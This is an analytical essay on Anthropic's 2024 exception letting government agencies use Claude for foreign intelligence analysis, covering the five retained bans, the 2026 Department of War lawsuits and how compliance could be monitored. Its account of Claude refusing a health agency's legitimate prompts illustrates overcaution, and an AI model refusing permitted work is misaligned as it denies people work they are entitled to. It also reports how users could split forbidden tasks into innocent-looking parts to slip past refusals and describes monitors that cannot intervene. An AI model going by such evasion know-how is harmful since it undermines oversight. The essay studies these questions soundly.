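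The evidence behind a warning can also help planners choose targets. To judge whether an army is about to attack, analysts find out where its headquarters, airfields and ammunition are. An official quoted in Arab News' *US intel did not suggest a preemptive strike from Iran* (2026) said various factors had created a "golden opportunity" to take out much of Iran's leadership. To use such an opportunity, planners need to know where the leaders are, and analysts may have located them for other reasons.

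Anthropic's claim is true but weak. Diplomats can hardly prevent an attack they don't expect, so they need warning, but the same warning also makes a preemptive strike possible. Anthropic's phrase describes a hoped-for benefit, and the announcement doesn't require an agency to give the assessment to diplomats or keep it from military planners.

### When an assessment reaches people choosing targets

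Military planners are among the usual readers of intelligence. In *What is Intelligence?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists senior military commanders among the agencies' customers. The CIA paper *Strategic Warning* includes "warfighters" among the officials whom analysis should help. The exception would therefore cover very little if it excluded every report a commander might read.

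Suppose an analyst uses Claude to explain why a neighboring country has moved its mobile missile launchers, and writes a report for the State Department. A week later, a military planner finds the report and uses it to choose targets. The analyst used Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, and it would be odd if the planner's decision turned that into a breach. But an analyst who asks Claude which launchers to destroy first is asking it to choose targets. That is outside the exception, and Anthropic's bans on weapons use and battlefield management would probably apply.

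A request that falls between these is harder to classify. Suppose a commander planning a strike needs the current location of a foreign government's launchers, and an analyst uses Claude to work out the coordinates from the day's reports. The coordinates meet the legal definition of foreign intelligence because they are information about a foreign government's capabilities. They meet it even though the National Security Act's definition of the National Intelligence Program leaves out military programs to acquire intelligence "solely for the planning and conduct of tactical military operations". That exclusion only determines which programs belong to a national system.

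The better test is what the analyst knows about how the answer will be used. If Claude's answer is going straight into a strike plan, Claude is helping to manage a battle, even if a person makes the final choice. If that use were allowed, an agency could use Claude for every step of targeting except the last. But this test is hard to enforce, because a negotiator checking compliance with a treaty could ask the same question about the launchers' location. Anthropic's published wording does not settle the case.

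### When foreign intercepts contain Americans' messages

Foreign officials talk to Americans, so an agency that lawfully intercepts a foreign trade minister's email will also get messages from the American executives and professors who write to the minister, even though it never targeted them.

These messages can themselves be foreign intelligence. One federal definition, in the United States Code's *Foreign intelligence information*, covers information relevant to protecting the country against foreign attack, sabotage or spying, "whether or not concerning a United States person". Under Executive Order 12333, United States persons are American citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. Agencies may keep and share foreign intelligence about them only under procedures that the Attorney General approves.

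If an analyst asks Claude what a minister in a foreign government wants from a coming negotiation, Claude may have to read an American professor's emails to the minister to understand the minister's replies. This is still ordinary foreign intelligence analysis because the minister is the subject. An exception that excluded every file containing an American's words would be almost impossible to use. The analyst would still have to check Claude's summary before sharing it, because the agency's procedures might not allow the report to name the professor.

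The analyst might instead ask Claude for everything the professor has written about American politics. The files are the same and the agency collected them lawfully, but the request is now about an American's domestic activities. The order bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States in order to learn about Americans' domestic activities. That rule covers collection and doesn't directly address searches of messages the agency already has.

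Anthropic's exception is easier to apply here. A search for an American's political views is not foreign intelligence analysis in the ordinary sense, and it comes close to the domestic surveillance that Anthropic's help-center page rules out. If the professor appeared to be secretly working for the minister's government, the search would be easier to defend because it would concern a foreign government's activities. It is unclear whether the exception would cover an analyst who suspected this without much evidence. That analyst could get an answer from Claude in seconds, whereas reading the whole mailbox might once have taken weeks.

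## The five prohibitions that stayed in force

Anthropic's names for the five bans it kept are shorthand. Its Usage Policy of 6 June 2024 has rules on all five subjects, but the words "disinformation", "domestic surveillance" and "malicious cyber operations" do not appear in it. Some of the rules are wider than the announcement suggests, and others are narrower.

The exception covered only analysis, so an agency that used Claude to write propaganda or break into a network would have broken the rules even if Anthropic had listed no prohibitions. The difficult requests are those that look like analysis but serve a prohibited purpose.

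Anthropic has revised these rules twice since the announcement, with changes taking effect on 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that the company's version history also lists a text effective on 26 June 2024, the day of the announcement. That text probably differed little from the 6 June version, which was still attached to Anthropic's federal purchasing terms in 2025.

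Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules. If so, the new wording is good evidence of how Anthropic understood the old wording, although an agency that accepted the old text agreed only to that text. Explicit wording still matters because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a customer or a company's own lawyers can now hold a team to what the text spells out.

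The threshold for enforcing all five bans has dropped. Under the 2025 text, Anthropic could cut off a user if it learned of a violation, and now it can do so if it suspects one, Rijo reports. Anthropic often cannot see what an agency does with Claude, so it may never be able to confirm a suspected violation.

### Disinformation

In 2023 Anthropic banned "disinformation campaigns". The June 2024 rewrite replaced that phrase with a section headed "Do Not Spread Misinformation", which covers misleading information about people, groups, laws and health, as well as conspiracy stories and fake personas. A separate rule in the elections section covers campaigns that use false information to discredit people or institutions.

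These rules cover more than the "disinformation campaigns" named in the announcement, because a single misleading leaflet could violate them. But the 2024 wording also left two possible loopholes for agencies. Half of the rules in the misinformation section applied to users who "create and disseminate" false material, so someone who had Claude draft a false story but never published it had arguably done only part of what those rules described. The ban on fake personas applied to those acting "without consent or legal right", and an intelligence agency might well claim a legal right to work under cover.

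Military deception is a hard case. Suppose an army plans to cross a river in the south and wants the enemy to expect it in the north, so it sends false radio messages and sets up inflatable tanks. The laws of war permit ruses like this, and few people would call them a disinformation campaign, because they target an enemy headquarters, not the public. Read literally, though, the 2024 rules prohibit the radio messages, because they give misleading information about an entity to a specific group. The exception would not apply, because writing the messages isn't analysis.

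Before anyone writes a false message, an analyst might ask Claude which signs the enemy general relies on to predict a crossing. This is analysis of a foreign commander's thinking, and the answer would be as useful to someone trying to work out whether the general is about to attack as to someone planning a deception. The exception should cover the request if the analyst is trying to understand the general, but if the analyst asks which false messages would fool the general, Claude is helping to create the deception.

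An army that plants a false story in a newspaper to deceive an enemy general also deceives the paper's other readers. That is disinformation in the ordinary sense, and the ban on disinformation would apply however good the military reason.

The September 2025 revision mostly loosened the related rules on politics. Anthropic replaced its broad bans on lobbying and campaign material with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting individual voters. In November 2026 it dropped the blanket ban on personalized voter targeting but tightened the rules on deception.

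Anthropic added a section on deceptive campaigns to the November 2026 text after state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic said it had already banned this activity, but in rules scattered across several sections. The new section also covers building or maintaining tools for such campaigns, so an agency could not have Claude write the software even if its own staff wrote the deceptive content.

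The two openings from 2024 are also gone. The main rule now covers users who "create or disseminate" misleading material, and the fake-persona rule no longer mentions a legal right. Another rule prohibits hiding the source of messages meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers". An enemy general is a decision-maker, so even battlefield deception is now harder to fit within the public rules.

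### Weapons

The announcement's ban on the "design or use" of weapons was wider than the 2024 weapons rule, which did not mention use. An agency's lawyer would have had to find a ban on using weapons in other parts of the policy.

One candidate was the ban on facilitating "any act of violence" against people or property. Taken literally, the ban covers every air strike, but it appears in a section on extremism and hateful behavior, and Anthropic probably didn't write it with armies in mind.

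The other candidate was the ban on battlefield management, which Anthropic listed in the surveillance section as an example of tracking people without consent. Software that follows enemy soldiers by their phones fits that description well, but software that follows ships and radar stations fits it less well because it doesn't track anyone in particular. Anthropic may have regarded all battlefield management as tracking, or it may have meant to ban only the kind that tracks people.

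Suppose an air force has a list of 400 possible targets, including bridges, radar stations and fuel depots. It asks Claude to write a program that ranks them by military value and expected civilian deaths. The program does not fire any weapons, and a commander makes every decision about what to strike.

The program is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but the 2024 rule also covered "other systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". A ranking of what to bomb comes close to that, though the air force would reply that it built the program partly to reduce deaths. The battlefield management rule fits better, but it concerns people, and the program's targets include bridges and fuel depots. A lawyer could therefore have reasonably argued that the 2024 policy allowed the program. The announcement's ban on the "use" of weapons counts more clearly against the program, but the announcement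 was a blog post and has less force than the contract.

The policy has no exception for software that makes strikes more careful. A program that only flagged schools and hospitals so that planners could take them off the target list would be easier to defend morally, but it would still be part of planning strikes.

The September 2025 policy gave more detail on the most dangerous weapons, naming high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. This made little difference to an air force with conventional bombs. The November 2026 policy makes a much bigger difference because it bans developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and mounting weapons on drones or other vehicles. According to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic had found several attempts to develop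 weapon guidance or control software with Claude.

The new text makes it much more likely that the ban covers the ranking program. The air force's lawyer could still argue that "targeting", because it appears next to "fire control", means aiming a particular weapon, while the program helps staff choose targets days in advance. But the new text also prohibits planning the deployment of explosive devices. If that phrase covers aircraft bombs as well as homemade ones, it describes what the air force's planners are doing.

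These prohibitions do not prevent arms makers from being customers. The current policy does not "categorically prohibit" any industry, provided the use itself complies, so a missile manufacturer could use Claude for payroll but not for work on its missiles.

### Censorship

The censorship ban is a single line, which forbids users to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". The announcement uses only the word "censorship", which is broader. A government can also censor by blocking a whole social network, jailing an editor or passing a vague law against insulting the state. If an official asked Claude to draft that law, Claude would be helping with censorship without identifying any specific content.

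The policy also doesn't define "censor", so it can be unclear how an agency may use Claude against a foreign influence operation. Suppose that before an election an agency uses Claude to show that a foreign ministry runs 300 accounts posing as local voters. Identifying covert influence campaigns was one of Anthropic's examples of permitted work, and publishing the findings would censor nobody. The agency then asks Claude to list the accounts' posts so that it can send the list to the social media company for removal.

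A request from a government can carry an implied threat, although the agency could reasonably argue that it is reporting a breach of the company's rules on fake accounts and that the company is free to ignore the report. The US Supreme Court heard a dispute about such requests in *Murthy v. Missouri*, which it decided on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. It held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had gone too far.

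It makes a difference whether Claude lists accounts or posts. A list of accounts, with the evidence that a foreign ministry runs them, identifies who is speaking. The rule describes a list of posts chosen for what they say, such as every post claiming that the election is rigged, which would include posts by real voters who believed the claim and repeated it. The agency's request falls between the two, because it wants specific posts removed but chose them by author. On a literal reading, the ban covers that as well. A cautious agency would give the company the accounts and the evidence, and let the company find the posts.

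This ban has changed the least. Its wording is identical in June 2024 and November 2026, though Anthropic reworded the section heading, which by September 2025 read "Criminal Justice, Censorship, Surveillance, or Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. The current policy adds that the section does not prohibit content moderation, provided it doesn't serve one of the banned purposes. This protects a social media company that removes fake accounts under its own rules, but gives little protection to an agency that asks for the removal.

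### Domestic surveillance

The 2024 policy covered domestic surveillance only through its general ban on tracking people without consent. The domestic surveillance ban listed on Anthropic's help-center page is best understood as the part of that general ban that the exception did not lift.

It isn't clear whether "domestic" refers to places, which would cover a French tourist in Chicago, or to people, which would cover an American student in Paris. Executive Order 12333 puts special limits on surveillance techniques used inside the United States or against Americans abroad, so a careful US agency would assume that the ban protects both.

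The ban became a public dispute in September 2025. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. Two anonymous senior officials said the company would not make an exception for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. Its rules limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. The officials complained that the rules were vaguely worded and worried that Anthropic was enforcing them selectively for political reasons. Anthropic declined to comment.

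The complaint about vagueness is partly right. Albergotti notes that Anthropic did not define domestic surveillance for law enforcement. The suspicion of political motives is harder to support. Anthropic had restricted law enforcement uses since 2023, before the Trump administration took office, and its 2024 policy allowed little beyond office work and searches for missing persons. The contractors may also have been ineligible for an exception, because the tailoring clause covers only "governmental customers".

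Anthropic's rule requires the consent of the person being tracked, so a court order would not have solved the contractors' problem. If the FBI lawfully obtained a suspect's phone records, for example, it would still need an exception for a contractor to use Claude to map the suspect's movements. OpenAI, a competitor, bans "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti reads as allowing monitoring that the law permits.

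Anthropic reworded the law enforcement rules in September 2025 because the list of exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses were permitted. It said the rewording did not change what was allowed. Alongside the new policy, it published *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which prohibits using AI agents to monitor people's online activities or movements "without notification or consent". The policy's current tracking rule mentions only consent, and the guidance doesn't replace the policy, so a warning sign may not be enough, even though the guidance's wording could suggest that it is.

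The November 2026 changes have opposing effects. The 2024 policy banned all law enforcement uses except those it listed. The current policy allows law enforcement uses unless they impair people's liberty or rights or break another rule, so a police accountant, for example, no longer needs an exception.

The other rules now cover much more of what detectives do. Anthropic bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest. The tracking rule now includes monitoring "in law enforcement investigations" and covers a person's property, such as a car. Another rule bans improving tools built for prohibited surveillance, so a contractor could not use Claude to speed up a phone-tracking program even if Claude never saw the phone records.

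Anthropic replaced the express permission to search for missing persons with a statement that the section does not prohibit "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts". If "legal" applies to both nouns, the phrase covers reading case law and little else. If it applies only to "research", then "analysis" could cover searching for a missing person, but also most detective work, which would contradict the rules above it. The narrower reading is more likely. Anthropic probably doesn't object to police searching for missing people, but police can no longer cite an express permission.

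### Malicious cyber operations

Most of the June 2024 rules against hacking were in the privacy section. Anthropic prohibited gaining "unauthorized access" to computer systems, including by tricking people into giving it, and violating the security or availability of any network or device. Another section prohibited disrupting critical infrastructure and interfering with military bases, and it made no exception for those of an enemy.

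The announcement's word "malicious" refers to motive, while the policy's word "unauthorized" refers to permission. An agency that breaks into a terrorist group's email would deny acting maliciously, and many people would agree. Under the announcement alone, any agency with a good reason could use Claude to hack. But Anthropic also kept all its other restrictions, so the hacking would have to be authorized too.

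Suppose a US intelligence agency has every approval that American law requires to break into a foreign defense ministry's mail server, but the ministry has not authorized the intrusion. The 2024 rule did not specify whose authorization counted, so the agency's lawyer could argue that the US government's was enough. The next rule in the list would still apply, because it prohibited violating a network's security with or without authorization. The exception for analysis would not apply, because copying the ministry's email is collection.

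As with deception, an analyst could come close to a prohibited use without accessing the ministry's computers. The analyst might give Claude an informant's diagram of the ministry's network and ask which server holds the minister's email. The answer describes a foreign government's systems and could go into an ordinary report. But if the analyst asks which flaw in the server would let the agency in, Claude would be helping with the break-in by answering.

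In 2025 Anthropic moved most of the hacking rules into a new section. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* gives the section's title as "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems". Anthropic said it still supported searching for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. The November 2026 version adds "Without Authorization" to the title, and its rules on finding or exploiting vulnerabilities and on interception tools both specify "authorization of the system owner".

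This mostly settles the agency's case. The defense ministry owns the server, and a US court order cannot grant permission on the ministry's behalf. Some neighboring rules still use only the phrase "without authorization", which leaves room for legal argument, but the bans on malware and denial-of-service attacks don't contain that phrase. The section's exemption for security work also requires users to own or operate the system, or to have permission from its owner or an official bug-reporting program. Users must comply with the law as well, so an owner's permission does not excuse an illegal test.

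Anthropic has nevertheless said defense and intelligence agencies use Claude for "cyber operations", according to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*. The phrase could refer to defending the agencies' own networks, which the public rules allow. Or some agencies may have contracts with looser terms than Anthropic announced in 2024.

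### A trafficking network with a house in Houston

Suppose a trafficking ring recruits women in one foreign country, holds them in a second and sends some to a house in Houston, Texas. The recruiters are foreigners who have never been to the United States. The landlord is an American citizen who takes a monthly payment from the ring. In July 2024, a government analyst wants to use Claude to understand the network.

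The exception may apply only if Anthropic selected the analyst's agency. Otherwise the agency is under the public policy, which may still allow the use. The Houston police, for example, would almost certainly not be on Anthropic's list, but under the public rule on missing persons they could use Claude to look for a woman whose family had reported her missing, though not to build a case against her landlord.

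If Anthropic did select the agency, and the agency is a foreign intelligence service, the task must still be foreign intelligence analysis, meaning it must concern foreign people or organizations. Working out who runs the ring, which hotels it uses and how it moves money qualifies easily. The landlord's name will appear in the payment records, but that alone doesn't disqualify the work, because the analyst is studying how a foreign organization pays its bills. If the analyst asks Claude what other houses the landlord owns and who visits them, the work no longer qualifies, because the landlord is now the subject and the task has become a criminal investigation of an American.

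The analysis must also be legally authorized. For the foreign part of the network, the agency's general authority to analyze foreign intelligence is probably enough. Its procedures for information about Americans determine whether it may keep the landlord's name and pass it to another agency. A warrant for the landlord's phone would make an FBI search lawful, but it wouldn't turn an investigation of a Houston landlord into foreign intelligence analysis, which the exception also requires.

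A request that passes these tests can still violate one of the remaining prohibitions. The analyst, or a colleague who has read the analyst's report, might ask Claude for any of the following.

| Request | Relevant ban | Likely answer in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which route the ring will use next month | None | Allowed |
| Write messages from an invented job seeker to draw out a recruiter | Disinformation, through the rule on fake personas | Not allowed, unless the agency's legal right to work under cover counts |
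| Pick out the ring's false job ads so that the agency can have them removed | Censorship | Unclear, because few people would call removing a fraudulent ad censorship |
| Plot the landlord's movements around Houston | Domestic surveillance | Not allowed |
| Find a weakness in a foreign hotel's booking system | Malicious cyber operations | Not allowed |
| Rank the ring's safe houses abroad for a drone strike | Weapons and battlefield management | Probably not allowed |

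The women in the Houston house are the most uncomfortable case. The intelligence analyst may infer from the ring's messages that one of them is about to be moved, and could ask Claude to locate her from her phone's location data. The woman has not consented and is in the United States, so the request looks like domestic surveillance even though its purpose is to rescue her. The public policy allowed "law enforcement organizations" to search for missing persons, but the analyst doesn't work for one. A city police officer might therefore have been free to make this request when the analyst was not, even though the analyst's agency had special terms.

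The practical solution is for the agency to give the police what it knows about the ring and let them search for her. In July 2024 the police could have used Claude for that search. It is uncertain whether they could under the November 2026 policy, because the permission is gone and the tracking rule covers data the police already hold. The police also may not ask Claude whether to open an investigation into the landlord, because the policy now bars it from suggesting that decision.

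Under the last condition, the exception initially covered only models at ASL-2, so in July 2024 the analyst could use Claude 3 Sonnet to predict the ring's next route. If the agency had later switched to a model that Anthropic placed at a higher level, the exception would not have covered the same request until Anthropic extended it.

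## Whether the prohibitions bind every agency, and who can check

In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, to bring Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, people argued about whether Anthropic's bans would still apply. An Anthropic employee, who disclosed the conflict of interest, said they had confirmed internally that the partnership was subject to the same terms as the June announcement. The employee also quoted Anthropic's help-center page, which lists the five bans that remain.

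A critic called this a carefully worded non-denial. Anthropic introduces foreign intelligence analysis on that page with "For example", so the critic concluded that other agencies might have other exceptions.

### The argument over "For example"

The critic's reasoning has four steps:

1. Anthropic makes exceptions to its Usage Policy for some government customers.
2. It offers foreign intelligence analysis as an example, so there may be other exceptions.
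3. When Anthropic adds that all other restrictions remain, it is still describing the example. The sentence covers what an agency with that exception may not do.
4. Another agency's contract could therefore waive a different ban, such as the one on disinformation, and everything on the page would still be true.

The tailoring clause lets Anthropic change any restriction, which supports the first two steps. The dispute is about the third step. On the opposing reading, "all other use restrictions" covers every exception Anthropic makes, so no agency may use Claude for disinformation.

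Suppose a landlord writes to tenants: "We sometimes change the standard lease. For example, we may allow a dog. All other rules, including the ban on smoking, remain." A tenant with permission for a dog may not smoke. Most tenants would also guess that the landlord never allows smoking, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the ban. But the landlord hasn't promised that, and would not have lied if a tenant later negotiated permission to smoke.

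Anthropic's page can also be read two ways. The critic's reading fits the words slightly better, because "For example" has no purpose if there is only one exception, but the opposing reading fits the page's apparent aim of telling the public how much the rules are relaxed for governments. The June announcement supports the opposing reading even less, because Anthropic's promise there applies to one set of exceptions and does not rule out another.

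The critic also argued that if this were the only exception, Anthropic could easily have said so, or promised to publish every exception it made. Its failure to do either is weak evidence of a second, secret exception, because companies often avoid promises that would limit them later, even when they have nothing to hide.

The employee's confirmation is better evidence, but it covers only one partnership at one time, not later contracts or those Anthropic signed directly with agencies. The critic suspected that only a few employees had seen the contracts and that secrecy rules might stop them from discussing the terms with colleagues. Still, the employee had asked inside the company and posted the answer publicly, where a mistake would have been embarrassing.

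The argument resumed on LessWrong in 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Press reports described two "red lines" for Anthropic: mass domestic surveillance and AI making final targeting decisions without a human. One commenter inferred that Anthropic was willing to compromise on everything else, including disinformation. Another replied that absolutely refusing two things doesn't mean accepting all others, and that the help-center page explicitly keeps the disinformation ban. The first commenter answered, again, that the page only describes an example.

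### What the court records add

The critics were right that some contracts allowed more than the published exception did. As of January 2026, companies supplying Claude to the Department of War had accepted usage terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as foreign intelligence analysis, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

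Government hacking usually breaks the public policy's rule against unauthorized access, even if it isn't "malicious". The published exception did not cover intelligence collection. By January 2026, at least one set of government terms had waived more restrictions than the help-center page describes.

The records contain no sign that any contract waived the disinformation ban. But Anthropic says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it substantially agreed to let the Department use Claude for "all lawful uses", except for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The complaint doesn't list the restrictions Anthropic would have dropped, but these terms would presumably have permitted any deception campaign that the law allows. The 2026 commenter was therefore probably right about what Anthropic would have accepted. Since the negotiations failed,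 this is not evidence that an agency already had permission.

The help-center page makes clear that an agency whose only exception is for foreign intelligence analysis must obey the other bans. Only the contracts could show which agencies have only that exception and what the others may do.

They could also show who promised to follow the rules. The district court refers to terms that the Department's "platform partners" agreed to, and a Department memo mentions Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor", the company that holds the main contract with the government. When an agency gets Claude through a contractor, the contractor has promised Anthropic to follow the rules, but the agency may not have promised anything unless its own contract with the contractor repeats them. If an analyst then broke the disinformation ban, Anthropic's complaint would be against the contractor.

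### What Anthropic can see

The LessWrong critic also objected that an agency might ignore a ban even if everyone agrees it is in the contract. The critic cited the 2013 leaks by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, about surveillance of Americans, and US government disinformation campaigns on Facebook, which Facebook's rules prohibited.

The Snowden case is better evidence that agencies interpret their powers broadly than that they knowingly break the law. A secret court had approved the collection of Americans' phone records, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the statute the government relied on did not authorize it. The Facebook case supports the critic more directly, but Facebook could look for the fake accounts because it ran the service they used, whereas Anthropic often can't make such checks.

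Anthropic monitors ordinary customers' use of Claude for violations and also runs real-time safeguards. If a marketing firm asked Claude to write posts in the names of 200 invented voters, Anthropic might block the request, notice the pattern afterward, or both.

Since March 2025, the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic built for national security customers. The table compares Claude Gov with the commercial version, using the district court's findings and Anthropic's complaint.

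| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Department of War |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | Refuses many harmful requests | Refuses less, for example on classified documents and military operations |
| Automatic monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
| Anthropic's access to the results | Yes, at least on its own service | None |
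| Usage rules | Public Usage Policy | Looser negotiated terms |
| Anthropic's power to cut off a user | Can suspend or close the account | Cannot shut down a deployed model |

Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Department or to a main contractor. The Department and the cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real work, then decide whether to approve it. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the prompts or change how the model behaves. Changing Claude means training a replacement, which the Department would then test and approve. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch".

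The government initially gave a different account. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He called the model a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector.

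In the district court, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model, but argued that the company could hide changes in a new model before delivering it. The court found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage and ruled mostly for Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in September a different court upheld a related designation of Anthropic as a security risk, reasoning that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary of War's responsibility.

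The declarations are fairly reliable, even though Anthropic had a strong interest in stressing its lack of control while defending itself against an accusation of sabotage. The Department of War runs the systems and had good reason to dispute the declarations if they were wrong, but it did not. The declarations cover only that department's systems. Other agencies' classified systems probably work similarly, though the court made no finding about them.

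The facts that helped Anthropic in court also make its bans less reliable. Anthropic cannot disrupt a military operation, but it also cannot tell whether an analyst is searching for Americans' political views. The district court called the usage terms "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

Anthropic can still use its contractual right to ask, but a customer may take the question badly, as the Department did in 2026. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Department's software vendors, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The remark reached the Department, presumably through the vendor, and Michael cited it as a sign of hostility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Department that the company did not object to the use. After that, Anthropic's staff may well hesitate to ask, and vendors have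 little reason to report their own customer.

### Publishing the exceptions

The LessWrong critic wanted Anthropic to promise to publish every exception. This would expose Anthropic if it quietly dropped a ban, and it would have settled the argument over "For example". It would not reveal whether an agency had broken its contract.

Agencies would object that publishing the terms reveals what they do. A contract that permits hacking, for instance, suggests that the agency hacks. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the terms secret, since every government customer would ask for the loosest terms published.

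Anthropic could address much of this by listing the bans it has waived for at least one customer, without naming the customer. The 2026 case shows that such limited disclosure is possible, because the court's public order described the permission for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could also state which bans it has never waived, as it has done for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If it has never waived the ban on disinformation, it could answer the critics by saying so.

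### Auditors with security clearances

The critic also suggested letting a few Anthropic employees check how agencies use the models. The main obstacle is getting an agency to agree that an auditor needs to see a particular set of records. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and some of its staff hold personal clearances, but a clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets.

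An auditor with access to the prompts could detect breaches that are visible in the request, such as an analyst asking Claude to write posts for fake accounts or to summarize an American professor's politics. Reading prompts at random would rarely be enough. If one prompt in 10,000 broke the rules, an auditor who read 1,000 of them would have less than a 10% chance of finding one. The auditor could instead start with the prompts that have the highest risk scores, which Claude Gov already records.

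Some breaches would not appear in the prompts. If Claude located a missile launcher for an analyst who passed the coordinates to a strike planner, the auditor would see an ordinary intelligence question. Someone would have to trace how the agency used the coordinates to find the breach.

The Department would probably resist an audit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Michael similarly complained that Anthropic expected the Department to call it in real time for permission to cross a red line. An audit months later would be a more modest demand because it would not delay an operation, but the Department is unlikely to welcome one if it regards a question as hostile.

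Auditors employed by Anthropic would also be checking one of their employer's customers, and secrecy rules might stop them from explaining a serious finding to their managers. Using an independent auditor would remove the conflict of interest, but the same secrecy rules might still apply.

### Inspectors general and Congress

Inspectors general work inside federal agencies and investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking. They are much better placed than Anthropic to trace what happened to a report after Claude helped write it, because they can examine classified records and interview the people involved. They could, for example, detect an analyst using Claude for illegal surveillance.

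Inspectors general are less likely to detect a use that is lawful but breaks Anthropic's terms. Anthropic objects to mass surveillance partly because the law permits too much, so an inspector who checked only whether the agency had obeyed the law might find nothing wrong. An agency could copy the contract's bans into its internal rules, which would give the inspector a reason to check for violations. But the agency would have to want that scrutiny, and the president can dismiss inspectors general.

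Congressional committees can request the contracts, hold closed hearings and question officials under oath. Unlike outsiders, they could find out whether an agency's terms allow disinformation. But they depend heavily on what agencies tell them. When Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the law required him to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. The district court found that he sent six identical notices without that explanation. If a department leaves out what a statute requires, a committee can't count on it to report the misuse of an AI model when no statute requires it to.

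### Refusals built into the model

Anthropic can train Claude to refuse a request, and that training will still work on a classified network where nobody from the company can see the refusal. This prevents some breaches but doesn't detect them. For example, Claude might refuse to invent an American dissident's confession, but Anthropic would never learn that someone had asked.

Refusals are most useful when a request is plainly improper. Claude can't tell whether an analyst studying an enemy general wants to predict an attack or deceive the general, and it can't check that an agency has the legal authority it claims. A determined user could also split a forbidden task into parts that look innocent.

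Refusing too much is also a problem. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this, but the government later cited the episode against the company in court. Anthropic deliberately made refusals less common for national security customers.

The government's main technical worry in the lawsuit was that Anthropic might secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a future model. Anthropic could reduce that worry by telling the agency in advance what the model will refuse. The Department's own tests should reveal many of the refusals anyway. But an agency that knows about a refusal can reject the model, so in practice refusals limit an agency only as long as it accepts them.

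### Ending the contract

Before Anthropic could respond to a breach with termination, it would have to learn of the breach from an auditor, a leak or the agency itself. On a classified network, it would then need the agency or contractor to stop using the model, because Anthropic can't switch it off.

Even a willing customer could take months to stop using Anthropic's products. When President Trump ordered agencies to do so in February 2026, he gave the Department of War six months. The government might also refuse to let Anthropic withdraw. Hegseth had threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel companies to supply things it needs for national defense.

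Anthropic's remaining leverage is that it can decline to supply its next model, and older models soon become outdated. This gave it some leverage in March 2026, when Claude was reportedly the only leading AI model on the Department's classified systems. That leverage shrinks as competitors' models become available there, and Hegseth had already told Anthropic that the Department could choose from many other vendors.

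## How the exceptions changed between 2024 and 2026

Anthropic widened the exceptions considerably after June 2024 but announced very few of the changes. At first, agencies were allowed to analyze foreign intelligence. By January 2026, the Department of War's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and Anthropic was offering to drop almost every other restriction. Most of the public evidence comes from one news report and the 2026 lawsuits.

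### What became of the ASL-2 limit

The limit to ASL-2 models had no effect on agencies in June 2024, because Anthropic had not yet placed any model above that level. That changed in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), the protections were meant to make the model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules) and less likely to help someone develop biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

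Read literally, Anthropic's June 2024 post now kept agencies from using its best model, Opus 4, for intelligence analysis. An intelligence agency would have had to give its intercepted messages to a weaker model, even though a bank could give Opus 4 a thousand pages of company filings. The agency could still use Opus 4 for anything the public rules allowed, such as summarizing a personnel manual. This is an odd result, because the safety levels have little to do with the risks of intelligence work.

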